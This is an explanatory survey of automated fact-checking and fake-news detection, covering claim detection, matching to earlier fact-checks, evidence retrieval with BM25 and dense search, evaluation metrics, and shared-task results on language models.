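# Automated Fact-Checking and Fake-News Detection as Defences Against AI-Generated Disinformation

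## The two kinds of system and the surveys that describe them

Automated fact-checking uses software to find factual claims, gather evidence about them and predict whether the evidence supports them. Fake-news detection uses software to classify whole articles or social-media posts as genuine or fake, based on features such as their wording, their publisher or how people share them. Researchers developed both because checking by hand is slow. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2022) reports that a professional can need several hours or days to check one claim. Most early work dealt with falsehoods written by people. Language models, programs that write fluent text on request, can now produce false articles and posts at very little cost, and it is unclear how well the older tools handle them.

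Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. If two people pass on the same false rumour about a vaccine, one believing it and the other knowing it is false, only the second is spreading disinformation. The words are identical in both cases, which is why Guo and colleagues hold that fact-checking can help to detect misinformation but cannot separate it from disinformation. Misleading content can also be true. Their example is the boast "I have never lost a game of chess" from someone who has never played.

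"Fake news" has no agreed definition. Shu, Sliva and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Detection on Social Media*, limit it to news articles that are intentionally and verifiably false, which excludes honest mistakes and clearly labelled satire. Zhou and Zafarani (2018), in *A Survey of Fake News*, give a similar narrow definition and also a broad one, under which fake news is false news and "news" includes speeches, statements and posts. They include the broad definition because the available datasets record whether an item is false but contain little about what its author intended. In the detection literature, therefore, "fake news" usually means false content presented as news, and this is what detectors look for.

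A claim is a statement about the world that evidence could support or refute, such as "Over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January." "Cubist art is beautiful" is not a claim because it is an opinion, and "I woke up at 7 am today" is not one because nobody can collect the evidence.

### One statement, two systems

Guo and colleagues illustrate fact-checking with a remark by Donald Trump about manufacturing: "I brought back 700,000 jobs. Obama and Biden brought back nothing." Given this remark as input, a fact-checking system might retrieve official employment figures for both presidencies, compare them with each half of the remark, and return a label such as "refuted" and the figures it used. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, checked the remark by hand and rated it false.

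Suppose a website builds an article around the same remark. A fake-news detector assesses the article as a whole. In the formulation of Shu and colleagues, its input has three parts: the publisher (name, web domain, age), the content (headline, text, images) and a list of engagements, each recording a user, their post and the time. The detector is a function F, with F(a) = 1 if article a is fake news and F(a) = 0 otherwise, and a program learns this function from labelled articles. The detector may give weight to an excitable headline, an obscure domain or a burst of shares from accounts that shared earlier fakes, and it does not have to look up any job figures.

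The two systems therefore respond to different changes. If an editor rewrites the article in sober prose but keeps the numbers, a detector that relies on style has new input, while the fact-checker has the same claims to check. Correcting only the numbers may change the right answer for the fact-checker but gives the detector very little new input. An article-level label also has to cover everything in the article. Guo and colleagues object to the assumption that all the claims in a piece are correct or incorrect together, and note that human fact-checkers rarely work that way. The assumption fails for mixed-truth articles, which place a few false details in mostly accurate text.

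The literature does not separate the two kinds of system this neatly, so a system's inputs are a better guide to its type than its name. Zhou and Zafarani count comparison with known facts as one of four ways to detect fake news, alongside writing style, propagation and source credibility. *Fake News Theories* (Cao, Metzger and Zafarani, 2026) divides detectors into content-based and propagation-based systems and includes factual consistency among the content cues. Conversely, some early systems called fact-checkers used no evidence and predicted a verdict from the claim's wording and information about its speaker.

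### The fact-checking pipeline

The usual design of a fact-checking system goes back to Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel, who in 2014 described the work of human fact-checkers as a sequence of steps that programs might take over. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) lists the steps as extracting the statements to check, constructing appropriate questions, obtaining evidence from relevant sources and reaching a verdict. The design appealed partly because these steps resembled problems that researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing concerned with human language, already knew how to study.

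In 2022 Vlachos, with Guo and Schlichtkrull, set out a fuller version. It begins with claim detection, which picks out the statements that need checking from a speech or a stream of posts. Systems usually select claims by check-worthiness, meaning how much a claim deserves checking given its checkability, reach and possible harm. They produce either a yes or no for each sentence or a ranked list. Evidence retrieval then searches for information beyond the claim itself, such as text, tables or images. Most systems assume that their source, often Wikipedia or search engine results, is trustworthy, so in practice a claim counts as true if it agrees with that source.

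The last stage, claim verification, has two parts. Verdict prediction labels the claim based on the evidence. Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because many systems never assess the evidence they rely on. Many datasets add a label for insufficient evidence. Others copy the graded scales of fact-checking organisations, and one collection drew on sources whose scales ranged from 2 to 27 labels. Justification production explains the verdict. A list of the retrieved passages is a weak justification because readers still cannot see how the system got from the passages to the verdict.

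Other surveys divide the process differently. *Automated Fact-Checking* (Zeng, Abumansour and Zubiaga, 2021) uses two components, claim detection and claim validation, and includes retrieval in the second. It places claim matching, the search for an existing fact-check that answers the new claim, directly after detection. A match makes the remaining steps unnecessary. Guo and colleagues treat matching as a related task outside their framework. The 2014 step of constructing questions is no longer a separate stage, although some systems still generate questions to find evidence.

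These differences affect what a reported result means. FEVER is a widely used collection of 185,445 claims that annotators made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Because the claims are supplied, a score on FEVER measures retrieval and verification but not finding claims worth checking. Some experiments also supply the gold evidence, the passages that human annotators marked as deciding the claim, so their scores measure only verdict prediction.

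### Language models and the measures of performance

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict words. Generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word and adding it to the text. Models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned to fill in blanks, and researchers mostly adapt them to sort text into categories. This kind of training rewards likely wording, which can be false. A fluent but false statement is called a hallucination when a model produces it without being asked for a falsehood.

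Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, distinguish three roles for these models. Attackers use them to write and adapt false content, defenders use them to check it, and attackers can try to mislead the models used for checking.

Four measures recur in tests of both kinds of system. Suppose that a detector reads 1,000 articles, of which 100 are fake, with these invented results:

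| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fake articles | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True articles | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

A detector might check 1,000 articles, 100 of them fake, and flag 80 of the fake articles and 45 of the true ones. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of fake articles that it flags, here 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of true articles that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged articles that are fake, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision depends on how common fakes are. If only 10 of the 1,000 articles were fake, the same recall and false-positive rate would yield 8 correct flags and about 50 wrong ones, and precision would drop to roughly 14%.

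The F1 score combines precision P and recall R for one label as 2PR / (P + R). For the label "fake" in the table, it is 0.71. The label "true" has a precision of 855/875 and a recall of 855/900, so its F1 is 0.96. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.84, and so gives the rare label as much weight as the common one. Accuracy, the share of all articles that the detector labels correctly, gives the common label more weight. A program that flagged nothing would score 90% on accuracy here, but only 0.47 on macro-F1. With the three labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", macro-F1 averages three F1 scores.

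None of these figures measures whether a fact-checker had good grounds for its answer. FEVER's scoring rule therefore gives credit only when the system chooses the correct label and finds sufficient evidence.

### What the surveys cover

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 put generative models into general use, which makes it a convenient dividing line. Five of the main surveys are older. The two on fake news cover automation in the form of social bots, program-run accounts that can post and spread false stories. Zeng and colleagues list a COVID-19 dataset with 2,790 machine-made refuted claims, but as test material rather than as a threat. Nakov and colleagues give the subject one sentence, warning that text in the style of GPT-3, a generative model from 2020, might be hard to detect. Guo and colleagues go a little further, noting that a system that looks only at surface patterns will miss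 well-presented falsehoods, including machine-generated ones, and that readers sometimes find machine-written text more trustworthy than human writing.

*The State of Human-Centered NLP Technology for Fact-Checking* (Das and colleagues, 2023) continues the interest of Nakov and colleagues in what professional fact-checkers need. From 2024 on, the surveys focus on language models, though not always in the same role. *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs* (Chen and Shu, 2024) considers them both as a source of misinformation and as a means of detecting it. Two other 2024 surveys, by Vykopal and colleagues on generative models in fact-checking and by Dmonte and colleagues on claim verification, treat models as checking tools.

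Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination to Truth*, describe both of those surveys and add their own systematic review. From 14,685 search records, many of them duplicates, they selected 64 articles published between September 2022 and August 2025. They focus mainly on the accuracy of what language models write. Errors of this kind are accidental, so a method that catches them won't necessarily catch false claims that someone has deliberately chosen and polished.

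*The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveys fake news that combines text with images or video. A survey by Wei and colleagues (2026) covers attacks and defences together.

| Survey | Date | Before ChatGPT | Scope | Main conclusion or argument | Machine-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | 2017 | Yes | Fake news on social media | Content alone is not enough; detectors also need signals such as user engagement | Discusses bots that post and spread stories |
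| Zhou and Zafarani | 2018; journal version 2020 | Yes | Detection by knowledge, style, propagation and source | Detection should draw on several disciplines and be explainable | Counts bots among malicious spreaders |
| Zeng and colleagues | 2021 | Yes | Claim detection and validation | Software can take over the more mechanical steps | Lists a dataset with generated claims |
| Nakov and colleagues | 2021 | Yes | Tools for professional fact-checkers | What fact-checkers want and what technology offers overlap only in part | One sentence of warning |
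| Guo and colleagues | 2022 | Yes | The whole pipeline, with datasets and models | Biased datasets, conflicting sources and unfaithful explanations remain unsolved | Brief remarks |
| Chen and Shu | 2024 | No | Misinformation and language models | Models bring both opportunities and difficulties | Central |
| Vykopal and colleagues | 2024 | No | Generative models in fact-checking | Outside evidence can offset hallucination and outdated knowledge | Treats hallucination by the checking model |
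| Dmonte and colleagues | 2024 | No | Claim verification with language models | Repeated retrieval and splitting of claims can help with long or complex cases | Treats hallucination by the checking model |
| Rahman and colleagues | 2025 | No | Factual accuracy of language models | Current metrics are limited; models need validated outside evidence | Central, mainly as error |
| Ai and colleagues | 2026 | No | Fake news in text and images | Models that handle both together have displaced separate analysis | Covers synthetic and altered media |
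| Wei and colleagues | 2026 | No | Attacks, defences and weaknesses of checking systems | Defences lag behind attacks | Central |

Wei and colleagues compared published attacks with published defences and concluded that defences lag. For several attacks, including false stories tailored to a particular reader and long campaigns by simulated accounts, they found no direct defence in the misinformation literature. The comparison identifies gaps in published research but does not measure how often these attacks succeed, and a defence designed for something else might still offer some protection.

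They also compare their work with ten earlier works on language models and misinformation. Five cover the use of models to generate false content, but only one covers attacks on the evidence that fact-checkers retrieve. None covers attacks on the social signals, such as comments and shares, that propagation-based detectors use.

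## Finding claims to check and matching them to earlier fact-checks

A system given a speech or social-media post has to pick out the statements worth checking before it searches for evidence. For example, an invented post might read: "Mayor Holt is a disgrace. She took office in 2022. Since then she has shut half our libraries and crime has doubled. Next year will be worse."

The software first splits the post into its four sentences. It then keeps only the factual claims, removing the first sentence, which is an opinion, and the last, a prediction that no evidence can settle yet. The third sentence makes two claims that need different evidence, so the software divides it, a step researchers call decomposition. Neither half makes sense alone, because "she", "our" and "since then" depend on the rest of the post or on things the post never states. Rewritten to stand alone, the two claims might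 read "Mayor Anna Holt has closed half of Norbridge's public libraries since 2022" and "Crime in Norbridge has doubled since 2022". Finally, the software ranks the remaining claims by check-worthiness. The crime claim would probably come first, since it could frighten people and sway a vote. The claim about the year Holt took office would come last because it hardly matters, even though it is easy to check.

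Real systems often merge or reorder these steps. Whatever the order, a mistake in one step carries into later ones. For example, if the rewriting step supplies the wrong city, even a perfect search will return the wrong city's crime figures.

### Separating facts from opinion and rewriting claims

Much of the evidence on these steps comes from CheckThat!, an annual competition that scores research teams' systems on the same tasks and test data. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab* (Alam, Struß and colleagues, 2026) describes one task in which 21 teams built systems to label sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. The best macro-F1 was 0.85 in German, 0.81 in English and 0.69 in Arabic. In four languages for which the organisers supplied no training examples, the best scores ranged from 0.81 in Romanian to 0.51 in Greek. The Greek score is barely better than the 0.45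 a program would have scored by calling every sentence objective, since 236 of the 284 Greek test sentences were objective.

Even a perfect subjectivity label would be a rough filter, because a subjective sentence such as "She has shamefully shut half our libraries" can still contain a checkable claim. Alam and colleagues therefore treat subjectivity as a sign that a sentence needs more processing, such as extracting its claim, rather than as a reason to discard it.

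The rewriting step had its own task in 2025, called claim normalization. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 2 on Claim Normalization* (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2025) describes 28,012 posts in 20 languages, each paired with the claim as a fact-checker had worded it. One English post lists decades of research that produced no vaccine for HIV, cancer or the common cold, followed by the question "Less than a year for a Covid vaccine?" In the fact-checker's wording, the claim is that the lack of those vaccines should deter people from getting the Covid-19 vaccine. The post never states this, so a system has to infer it from a rhetorical question, and another reader could reasonably word it differently.

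The organisers scored the rewrites with METEOR, which measures word overlap with a reference rewrite on a scale from 0 to 1. The best English score was 0.46. This is hard to interpret because a good rewrite that uses different words can score low, and one that drops a "not" can score high. The references are imperfect too. For a French post about a baby born during a landslide in Bafoussam, Cameroon, the reference reads only "Born during the landslide in Bafoussam", which doesn't stand alone because it doesn't mention the baby.

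The methods of the two leading teams are more informative than the scores, because they show that some of the apparent skill at rewriting posts comes from finding claims that fact-checkers have already worded. One team, DS@GT, searched the training data for a similar post and reused its existing claim if the match was good. Otherwise it gave GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, three similar examples and used the model's output. DS@GT came first in seven of the 13 languages that had training posts. The other team, dfkinit2b, generated candidates with five different approaches and kept the one closest to their average. It won the remaining six languages and all seven for which the organisers supplied no training posts. In those seven, DS@GT had nothing in the same language to reuse and finished between third and fifth.

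*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three tasks of the 2026 edition: finding the scientific paper that a post alludes to, judging claims that involve numbers or dates, and writing a complete fact-checking article. *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes the system that won the first task against 36 other teams. The table shows results from both years, but its rows can't be compared because each task has its own measure.

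| Year | Task | Languages | Data | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Label sentences as subjective or objective | Nine, four of them without training data | 12,923 sentences in the five training languages | Macro-F1: German 0.85, English 0.81, Greek 0.51 |
| 2025 | Rewrite a post as a standalone claim | 20, seven of them without training data | 28,012 posts | METEOR: Tamil 0.63, English 0.46, Korean 0.13 |
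| 2025 | Judge claims with numbers or dates | English, Spanish, Arabic | 16,675 claims in English | Macro-F1: English 0.60 |
| 2026 | Find the paper a post alludes to | English, German, French | 15,699 English training pairs; about 1,500 pairs each in German and French | MRR@5: 0.76 on average |

For each post, MRR@5 gives a system 1 point if the right paper comes first in its list, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to 1/5 for fifth place and 0 for anything lower. The final score is the average over all posts.

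### How the ranking of claims developed

ClaimBuster was the first system built to rank claims by check-worthiness. According to *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab on Automatic Identification and Verification* (2018), its training sentences came from 30 American election debates held between 1960 and 2012, and students, professors and journalists labelled each one as non-factual, factual but unimportant, or check-worthy. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020) presents a public collection, with the same labels, of 23,533 sentences from every general-election presidential debate up to 2016. The collection was the work of 101 trained coders over two years.

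According to Nakov and colleagues, ClaimBuster represented each sentence by its sentiment, the names in it, its parts of speech, its words and its length. It learned from labelled examples how strongly each of these features indicated a claim worth checking. Some later systems added features of the surrounding debate, because a reply such as "That's simply not true" can make the sentence before it worth checking.

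From about 2020, CheckThat! teams replaced hand-picked features with BERT and its relative RoBERTa. They fine-tuned these models, or trained them further, on labelled sentences so that the models learned which patterns mattered. The labels were still a problem because a newsroom that checks ten sentences in a debate will miss others that deserved a check, and ordinary training counts every unchecked sentence as a negative example. One remedy, positive-unlabelled learning, treats the unchecked sentences as unknown. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) compares three check-worthiness tasks and finds that a shared method based on this idea beat the previous best results on two. On political speeches, the model did better without positive-unlabelled learning, apparently because the labels were much more subjective.

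With a generative language model, the user can instead write an instruction that defines a check-worthy claim, perhaps with a few examples, and the model applies it without further training. A newsroom that cares most about health could change the instruction in a minute, whereas a fine-tuned ranker would need new labels. The shared tests provide little evidence of how well this works. In the 2025 subjectivity task, most teams still fine-tuned BERT-type models, though a few tried prompting and one had several models debate the label. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition of CheckThat! included a task on ranking claims by check-worthiness, which had been part of the lab since 2018, so the competition provides no common score for recent language models at this step.

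### Why check-worthiness has no single correct answer

*A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019) compares what nine news and fact-checking organisations, including PolitiFact, CNN and The Guardian, chose to check in four debates of the 2016 American election. The debates contained 5,415 sentences, only one of which all nine organisations chose.

The nine may have disagreed less than their choices suggest, because each had limited time and space, and an editor who leaves a claim out may still think it deserves a check. Fact-checkers also tend to comment on a repeated claim only once, so the organisers of the 2018 CheckThat! task marked the repetitions themselves. Nakov and colleagues describe the choice as a balance between the harm a claim might do and the effort of checking it, which differs from place to place. Where a government publishes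 no reliable statistics, a claim about unemployment may be important but impossible to check. They conclude that lists of past choices are a poor guide to which claims deserve checking.

Annotators disagree about which claims are worth checking, even with unlimited time and written guidelines. For *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), three people labelled check-worthy claims in hate speech. Their agreement was 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Merging the non-factual and unimportant labels raised it only to 0.57. Agreement between pairs of annotators, on a similar measure called Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.49 to 0.63. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) reports that all three annotators relatively rarely gave a claim made in parliament the same check-worthiness score, though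 two of the three agreed much more often. Some of the disagreement arises because annotators' backgrounds and expertise affect what they consider worth checking.

A ranker's score therefore measures how closely its choices match those of a particular group of people. ClaimBuster's developers did not try to copy any one organisation's choices, and later compared its output with the choices of CNN and PolitiFact. No ranker could match both organisations perfectly where their choices differed. A newsroom can usefully test a ranker by checking whether the top of its list contains claims that the newsroom's own staff are glad to have seen.

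### Matching a claim to an earlier fact-check

If a standalone claim has already been fact-checked, claim matching can save most of the work of checking it again. The search usually starts with an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares the new claim's embedding a with the embedding b of every stored fact-check, usually by cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is close to 1 when a and b point in nearly the same direction. It then ranks the stored fact-checks by similarity and keeps the top few.

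A high similarity score doesn't establish that two claims mean the same thing. "Holt has closed half of Norbridge's libraries" and "Holt has not closed half of Norbridge's libraries" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may well be close. A person or a second model therefore has to compare the new claim with each candidate and confirm that the people, places, quantities and dates agree. Dates need particular care. Nakov and colleagues point out that a claim about infection rates can be wrong today and right next week, which would make an old verdict on the same sentence misleading.

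Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025) organised the largest multilingual test of the search step, a competition they analyse in *SemEval-2025 Task 7*. Its training data came from a collection of 205,751 claims that 142 organisations had fact-checked and 28,092 posts from Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. In the monolingual part, post and fact-check were in the same language, and the test covered ten languages, with 4,276 posts and 260,880 stored claims. In the crosslingual part, the languages could differ, and systems had to match 4,000 posts against 272,447 claims. A system succeeded on a post if its first ten results included at least one correct claim.

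The best team succeeded on 96.0% of posts in the monolingual part, averaged over languages, and on 85.9% in the crosslingual part. BM25, an older method that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, reached 81.2% and 60.3% on English translations of the same texts. In the monolingual part, the best team scored well even in Turkish (94.8%) and Polish (92.6%), for which the organisers provided no training examples, although teams overall tended to score lower in these two languages than in the others.

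Two of the strongest systems, TIFIN India and RACAI, both had monolingual scores of 93.8% but used different methods. TIFIN India translated everything into English, retrieved 50 candidates by embedding and had a large language model reorder them. RACAI kept the original languages and used a single fine-tuned embedding model with no reordering. The training method mattered more than the choice between translation and multilingual models. Three of the five leading systems that Peng and colleagues describe had fine-tuned their embeddings on pairs of posts and matching claims, contrasted with non-matching ones, and using deliberately difficult non-matching claims helped further.

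The crosslingual figure is weaker evidence about rare language pairs than it seems, because about 44% of the test pairs joined a Hindi post to an English fact-check and most of the others also involved English. The figure may also be too low. Some results counted as failures were probably correct, since the organisers had manually inspected the original collection and found many valid but unrecorded links between posts and claims.

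A larger limitation is that every post in the test had a matching fact-check, whereas most text in a real stream has none. In the debate and speech transcripts behind *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers* (2021), 125 of 5,054 sentences, or 2.5%, could be verified using a database of 16,663 fact-checked claims. If a matcher found the right fact-check for 95% of those 125 sentences and wrongly offered one for 5% of the rest, it would return about 119 correct matches and 246 wrong ones. The success rate in the SemEval test doesn't penalise such errors, so a newsroom can't use it to decide whether to act on a match without reading it. Judging a match isn't trivial either. Three annotators judged whether the stored claims settled the sentences in the transcripts, and their agreement on the verdict was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, another scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

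The 2026 CheckThat! task on scientific papers poses a related search problem, and here too every post had a matching paper. The winning system retrieved candidates by embedding, reordered them by similarity with one language model, and then added a verification stage in which a larger model reordered them again.

### Language models measured stage by stage

The competitions test each step with different systems and data. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces FactArena, which tests the same language model on several stages in a row. The study tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on 400 complex claims based on Wikipedia. Each model split a claim into smaller ones, summarised evidence from the top result of a Google search, and wrote a verdict with a justification. FactArena's "claim extraction"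 stage therefore tests whether a model can break down a claim it is given, not whether it can find claims in a speech or an article.

There is no single right way to split a claim, so a panel of four language models compared the outputs of two anonymous models at a time and picked the better one. The results feed into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

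P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

| Model | Splitting claims | Gathering evidence | Overall rating | Correct verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI o3 | 1188 | 1352 | 1320 | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1096 | 1130 | 1128 | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1046 | 1066 | 1084 | 66.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 920 | 917 | 920 | 60.9% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 899 | 845 | 842 | 51.8% |

o3 was rated highest at splitting claims, 92 points ahead of second-placed DeepSeek-R1, which means the panel would prefer o3's version to DeepSeek-R1's about 63% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most correct verdicts of all 16 models but came fifth at splitting claims. Llama 4 Maverick had better verdicts than DeepSeek-R1 but came second from last at splitting. A benchmark that only counts correct verdicts would miss these differences in how well models split claims.

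The ratings are relative, so they don't show how often even o3 split a claim badly. They also depend on the four judging models, which were contestants too, although none could judge its own answers. The panel built its guideline for a good split by merging the contestants' answers. When five human experts judged 100 of the comparisons, the panel's joint vote agreed with them 75% of the time, which is enough to trust the large gaps in the table but not the small ones.

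### Paraphrases, new claims and mixed-truth articles

The results of these competitions suggest where claim detection and matching would struggle with large amounts of machine-written text, although none of the competitions was designed to measure this. The problems differ between three situations.

In the first case, someone uses a language model to produce a thousand versions of one false claim. Matching by meaning is well suited to this. In the SemEval test, embeddings outperformed BM25, which relies on shared words, and rewriting many versions into the same standalone claim would make the search easier. If the 96% success rate carried over, the search would miss about 40 of the thousand versions. But that rate comes from posts that people happened to share, and an attacker with access to a similar matcher could keep generating versions and publish only those it misses.

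FactArena partly tests how machine rewording affects verdicts, but it doesn't test the effect on matching. Lin and colleagues took the 85 claims that every tested model had judged correctly and had OpenAI's o4-mini reverse their meaning. Average accuracy fell from 100% to 68%. Where all the models still succeeded, o4-mini then wrote harder versions with the same meaning, and accuracy fell further, though by less each time. Some of the first drop was expected, because accuracy on claims chosen for a perfect score can only fall, and any faulty reversals by o4-mini would also count as errors by the models. Still, a model that judged one wording correctly could misjudge the next.

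In the second situation, the model invents many different falsehoods. Matching can't help because no fact-check exists yet, so a matcher should return nothing. The ranker has to choose among far more candidates. If it relies on wording, it is easy to manipulate, because a language model can put names, figures and alarming consequences into every sentence. Counting how many people have seen or shared a claim would push most of the invented ones down the list, but it would mean waiting until a falsehood has begun to spread.

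Mixed-truth articles are probably the hardest case. Suppose a long article makes 40 factual claims, one of them false, and a newsroom can check five. If the ranking is unrelated to truth, the false claim has a one in eight chance of being checked. The chance is lower if the writer hides the falsehood in a minor detail, such as a date or sample size, because check-worthiness ranking favours claims that look important. Rewriting the article as a shorter claim can remove the detail altogether. The organisers' baseline system for claim normalization was instructed to identify "the central claim" in a post, and in an article of this kind the central claim is true. A system could avoid this by splitting the article into its 40 claims and checking them all, but this would require many more searches and could lead it to reject some of the 39 true claims.

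## Retrieving evidence

If no earlier fact-check matches a claim, the system has to look for evidence itself. It starts with the claim, preferably along with the date it was made, and searches either a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or the web. The search returns a ranked list of passages. The order matters because the model that decides the verdict reads only the top of the list. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which each search returned up to 40 passages and the model read at most eight.

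### Ranking passages

BM25, the word-counting method that served as a baseline for claim matching, is also a common way to rank evidence. It gives a passage D this score for a claim Q:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) · f(q, D) · (k₁ + 1) / (f(q, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / L))

The sum runs over the words q in the claim, usually without common ones such as "of". f(q, D) is the number of times q occurs in the passage, |D| is the passage's length in words, and L is the average length of a passage in the collection. The constant k₁, often 1.2, limits how much a passage gains by repeating a word. The constant b, often 0.75, sets how strongly the formula penalises long passages. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight:

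IDF(q) = ln(1 + (N − n(q) + 0.5) / (n(q) + 0.5))

Here N is the number of passages in the collection and n(q) is the number that contain q.

Take the claim "Holt closed half of Norbridge's libraries" and an invented collection of 1,000 passages with an average length of ten words. Two of the passages are:

- A: "The council shut six of the twelve libraries in Norbridge."
- B: "Holt closed the Norbridge festival half an hour late after heavy rain."

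| Word | Passages containing it | IDF | In A | In B |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Holt | 50 | 2.99 | No | Yes |
| closed | 100 | 2.30 | No | Yes |
| half | 100 | 2.30 | No | Yes |
| Norbridge | 200 | 1.61 | Yes | Yes |
| libraries | 20 | 3.89 | Yes | No |

Passage A has ten words, exactly the average, so each matching word contributes its full IDF, for a total of 1.61 + 3.89 = 5.50. Passage B has twelve words, so each match contributes slightly less, 2.2 / (1 + 1.2 × 1.15) = 0.924 of its IDF, for a total of 0.924 × 9.20 = 8.50. BM25 therefore ranks the festival passage above the library passage, although only the library passage bears on the claim. The formula does not account for "shut" meaning "closed" or six being half of twelve.

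Dense retrieval compares meanings instead, using the same embeddings and cosine similarity as claim matching. The system computes an embedding for every passage in advance, so for each new claim it only has to compute one more embedding and search for its nearest neighbours. This would probably put passage A first. But embeddings can blur exact names and numbers, which BM25 handles well, and neither approach is always better. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* that two systems built on dense retrieval far outperformed word matching on biomedical abstracts but not on web pages.

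Many systems therefore combine the two rankings. A common method, reciprocal-rank fusion, gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) points for each list it appears on. A passage ranked third on both lists gets 2/63 (0.032), so it places above one ranked first on one list and missing from the other, which gets 1/61 (0.016).

Reranking then improves the order of the top candidates. An embedding model processes the claim and the passage separately, whereas a reranker processes them together and can detect, for example, that the passage is about a different Holt. This is too slow to do for millions of passages, so systems rerank only a few dozen.

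All these methods struggle when the evidence has little in common with the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues give the example "The founder of Acme was born in France", which takes three passages to check: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only the word "France" with the claim. A system can find these passages by having a language model write a series of search questions, using each answer in the next question: "Who founded Acme?", "Where was Mira born?" and "What country is Alder in?" *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes two other approaches. InFact splits a claim into up to ten questions, while HerO has a language model write an imaginary fact-check and then searches for real texts that resemble it.

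### Searching again when unsure

Older systems searched once and then gave a verdict based on what they found. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) merged the two steps. A language model receives the claim and any evidence gathered so far. If it is confident, it answers true or false. Otherwise it writes a search query, the system adds the results to the evidence, and the model tries again, up to a fixed limit.

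On 559 claims from the output of language models, FIRE was about as accurate as three earlier systems. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, it cut model costs by an average factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5. It saved money largely by searching less, and on one of the three test sets GPT-4o-mini judged most claims without searching at all. When Xie and colleagues turned searching off, the larger GPT-4o did about as well as before on two of the three sets. These tests are therefore little guide to how FIRE would handle an event missing from the model's training data.

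*DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that repeated search can help. In this system, which handles text and images, a language model chooses among web search, image search, reverse image search and a tool that guesses where a photo was taken, then summarises the results and picks a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough information", the system runs another round, up to three in total. Restricting it to one round lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 47.7% on MOCHEG, a benchmark of real claims with text and image evidence, and from 69.7% to 63.3% on 300 claims published after GPT-4o's training data ended. GPT-4o without search got 35.2% of these newer claims right.

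ClaimCheck, built by Putta and colleagues, follows a similar plan with a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. It writes search queries, summarises each page it finds, discards unhelpful ones and combines the rest into a single analysis. The model then decides whether it needs another search to fill a gap in the evidence. ClaimCheck reached 76.4% accuracy on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had checked. DEFAME scored 70.5% on the same claims, but it searched the benchmark's stored web pages while ClaimCheck searched the live web. Putta and colleagues did not test ClaimCheck without repeated searches, so it is unknown how much these searches contribute to its accuracy.

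Pavlíček and colleagues found no such benefit when they compared one search with several kinds of repeated search on 293 claims. In small collections containing only the annotators' evidence, a single search found everything needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. Further rounds used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. In the full collections, which included some 20 million Wikipedia passages, single-search accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower, and no form of repeated search recovered the lost accuracy. The study used one fairly small model, and a stronger one might write better follow-up queries. There was also more room for a second round to help DEFAME, since each of its web searches returned only three pages.

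### False claims without counter-evidence

More searching can't help if nobody has published the evidence. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that this is normal when a false claim first circulates. They give the example "Half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine". Reliable outlets would probably report this if it were true, but no one had any reason to write that vaccine production would spare the sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by finding its source and showing that it rested on the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

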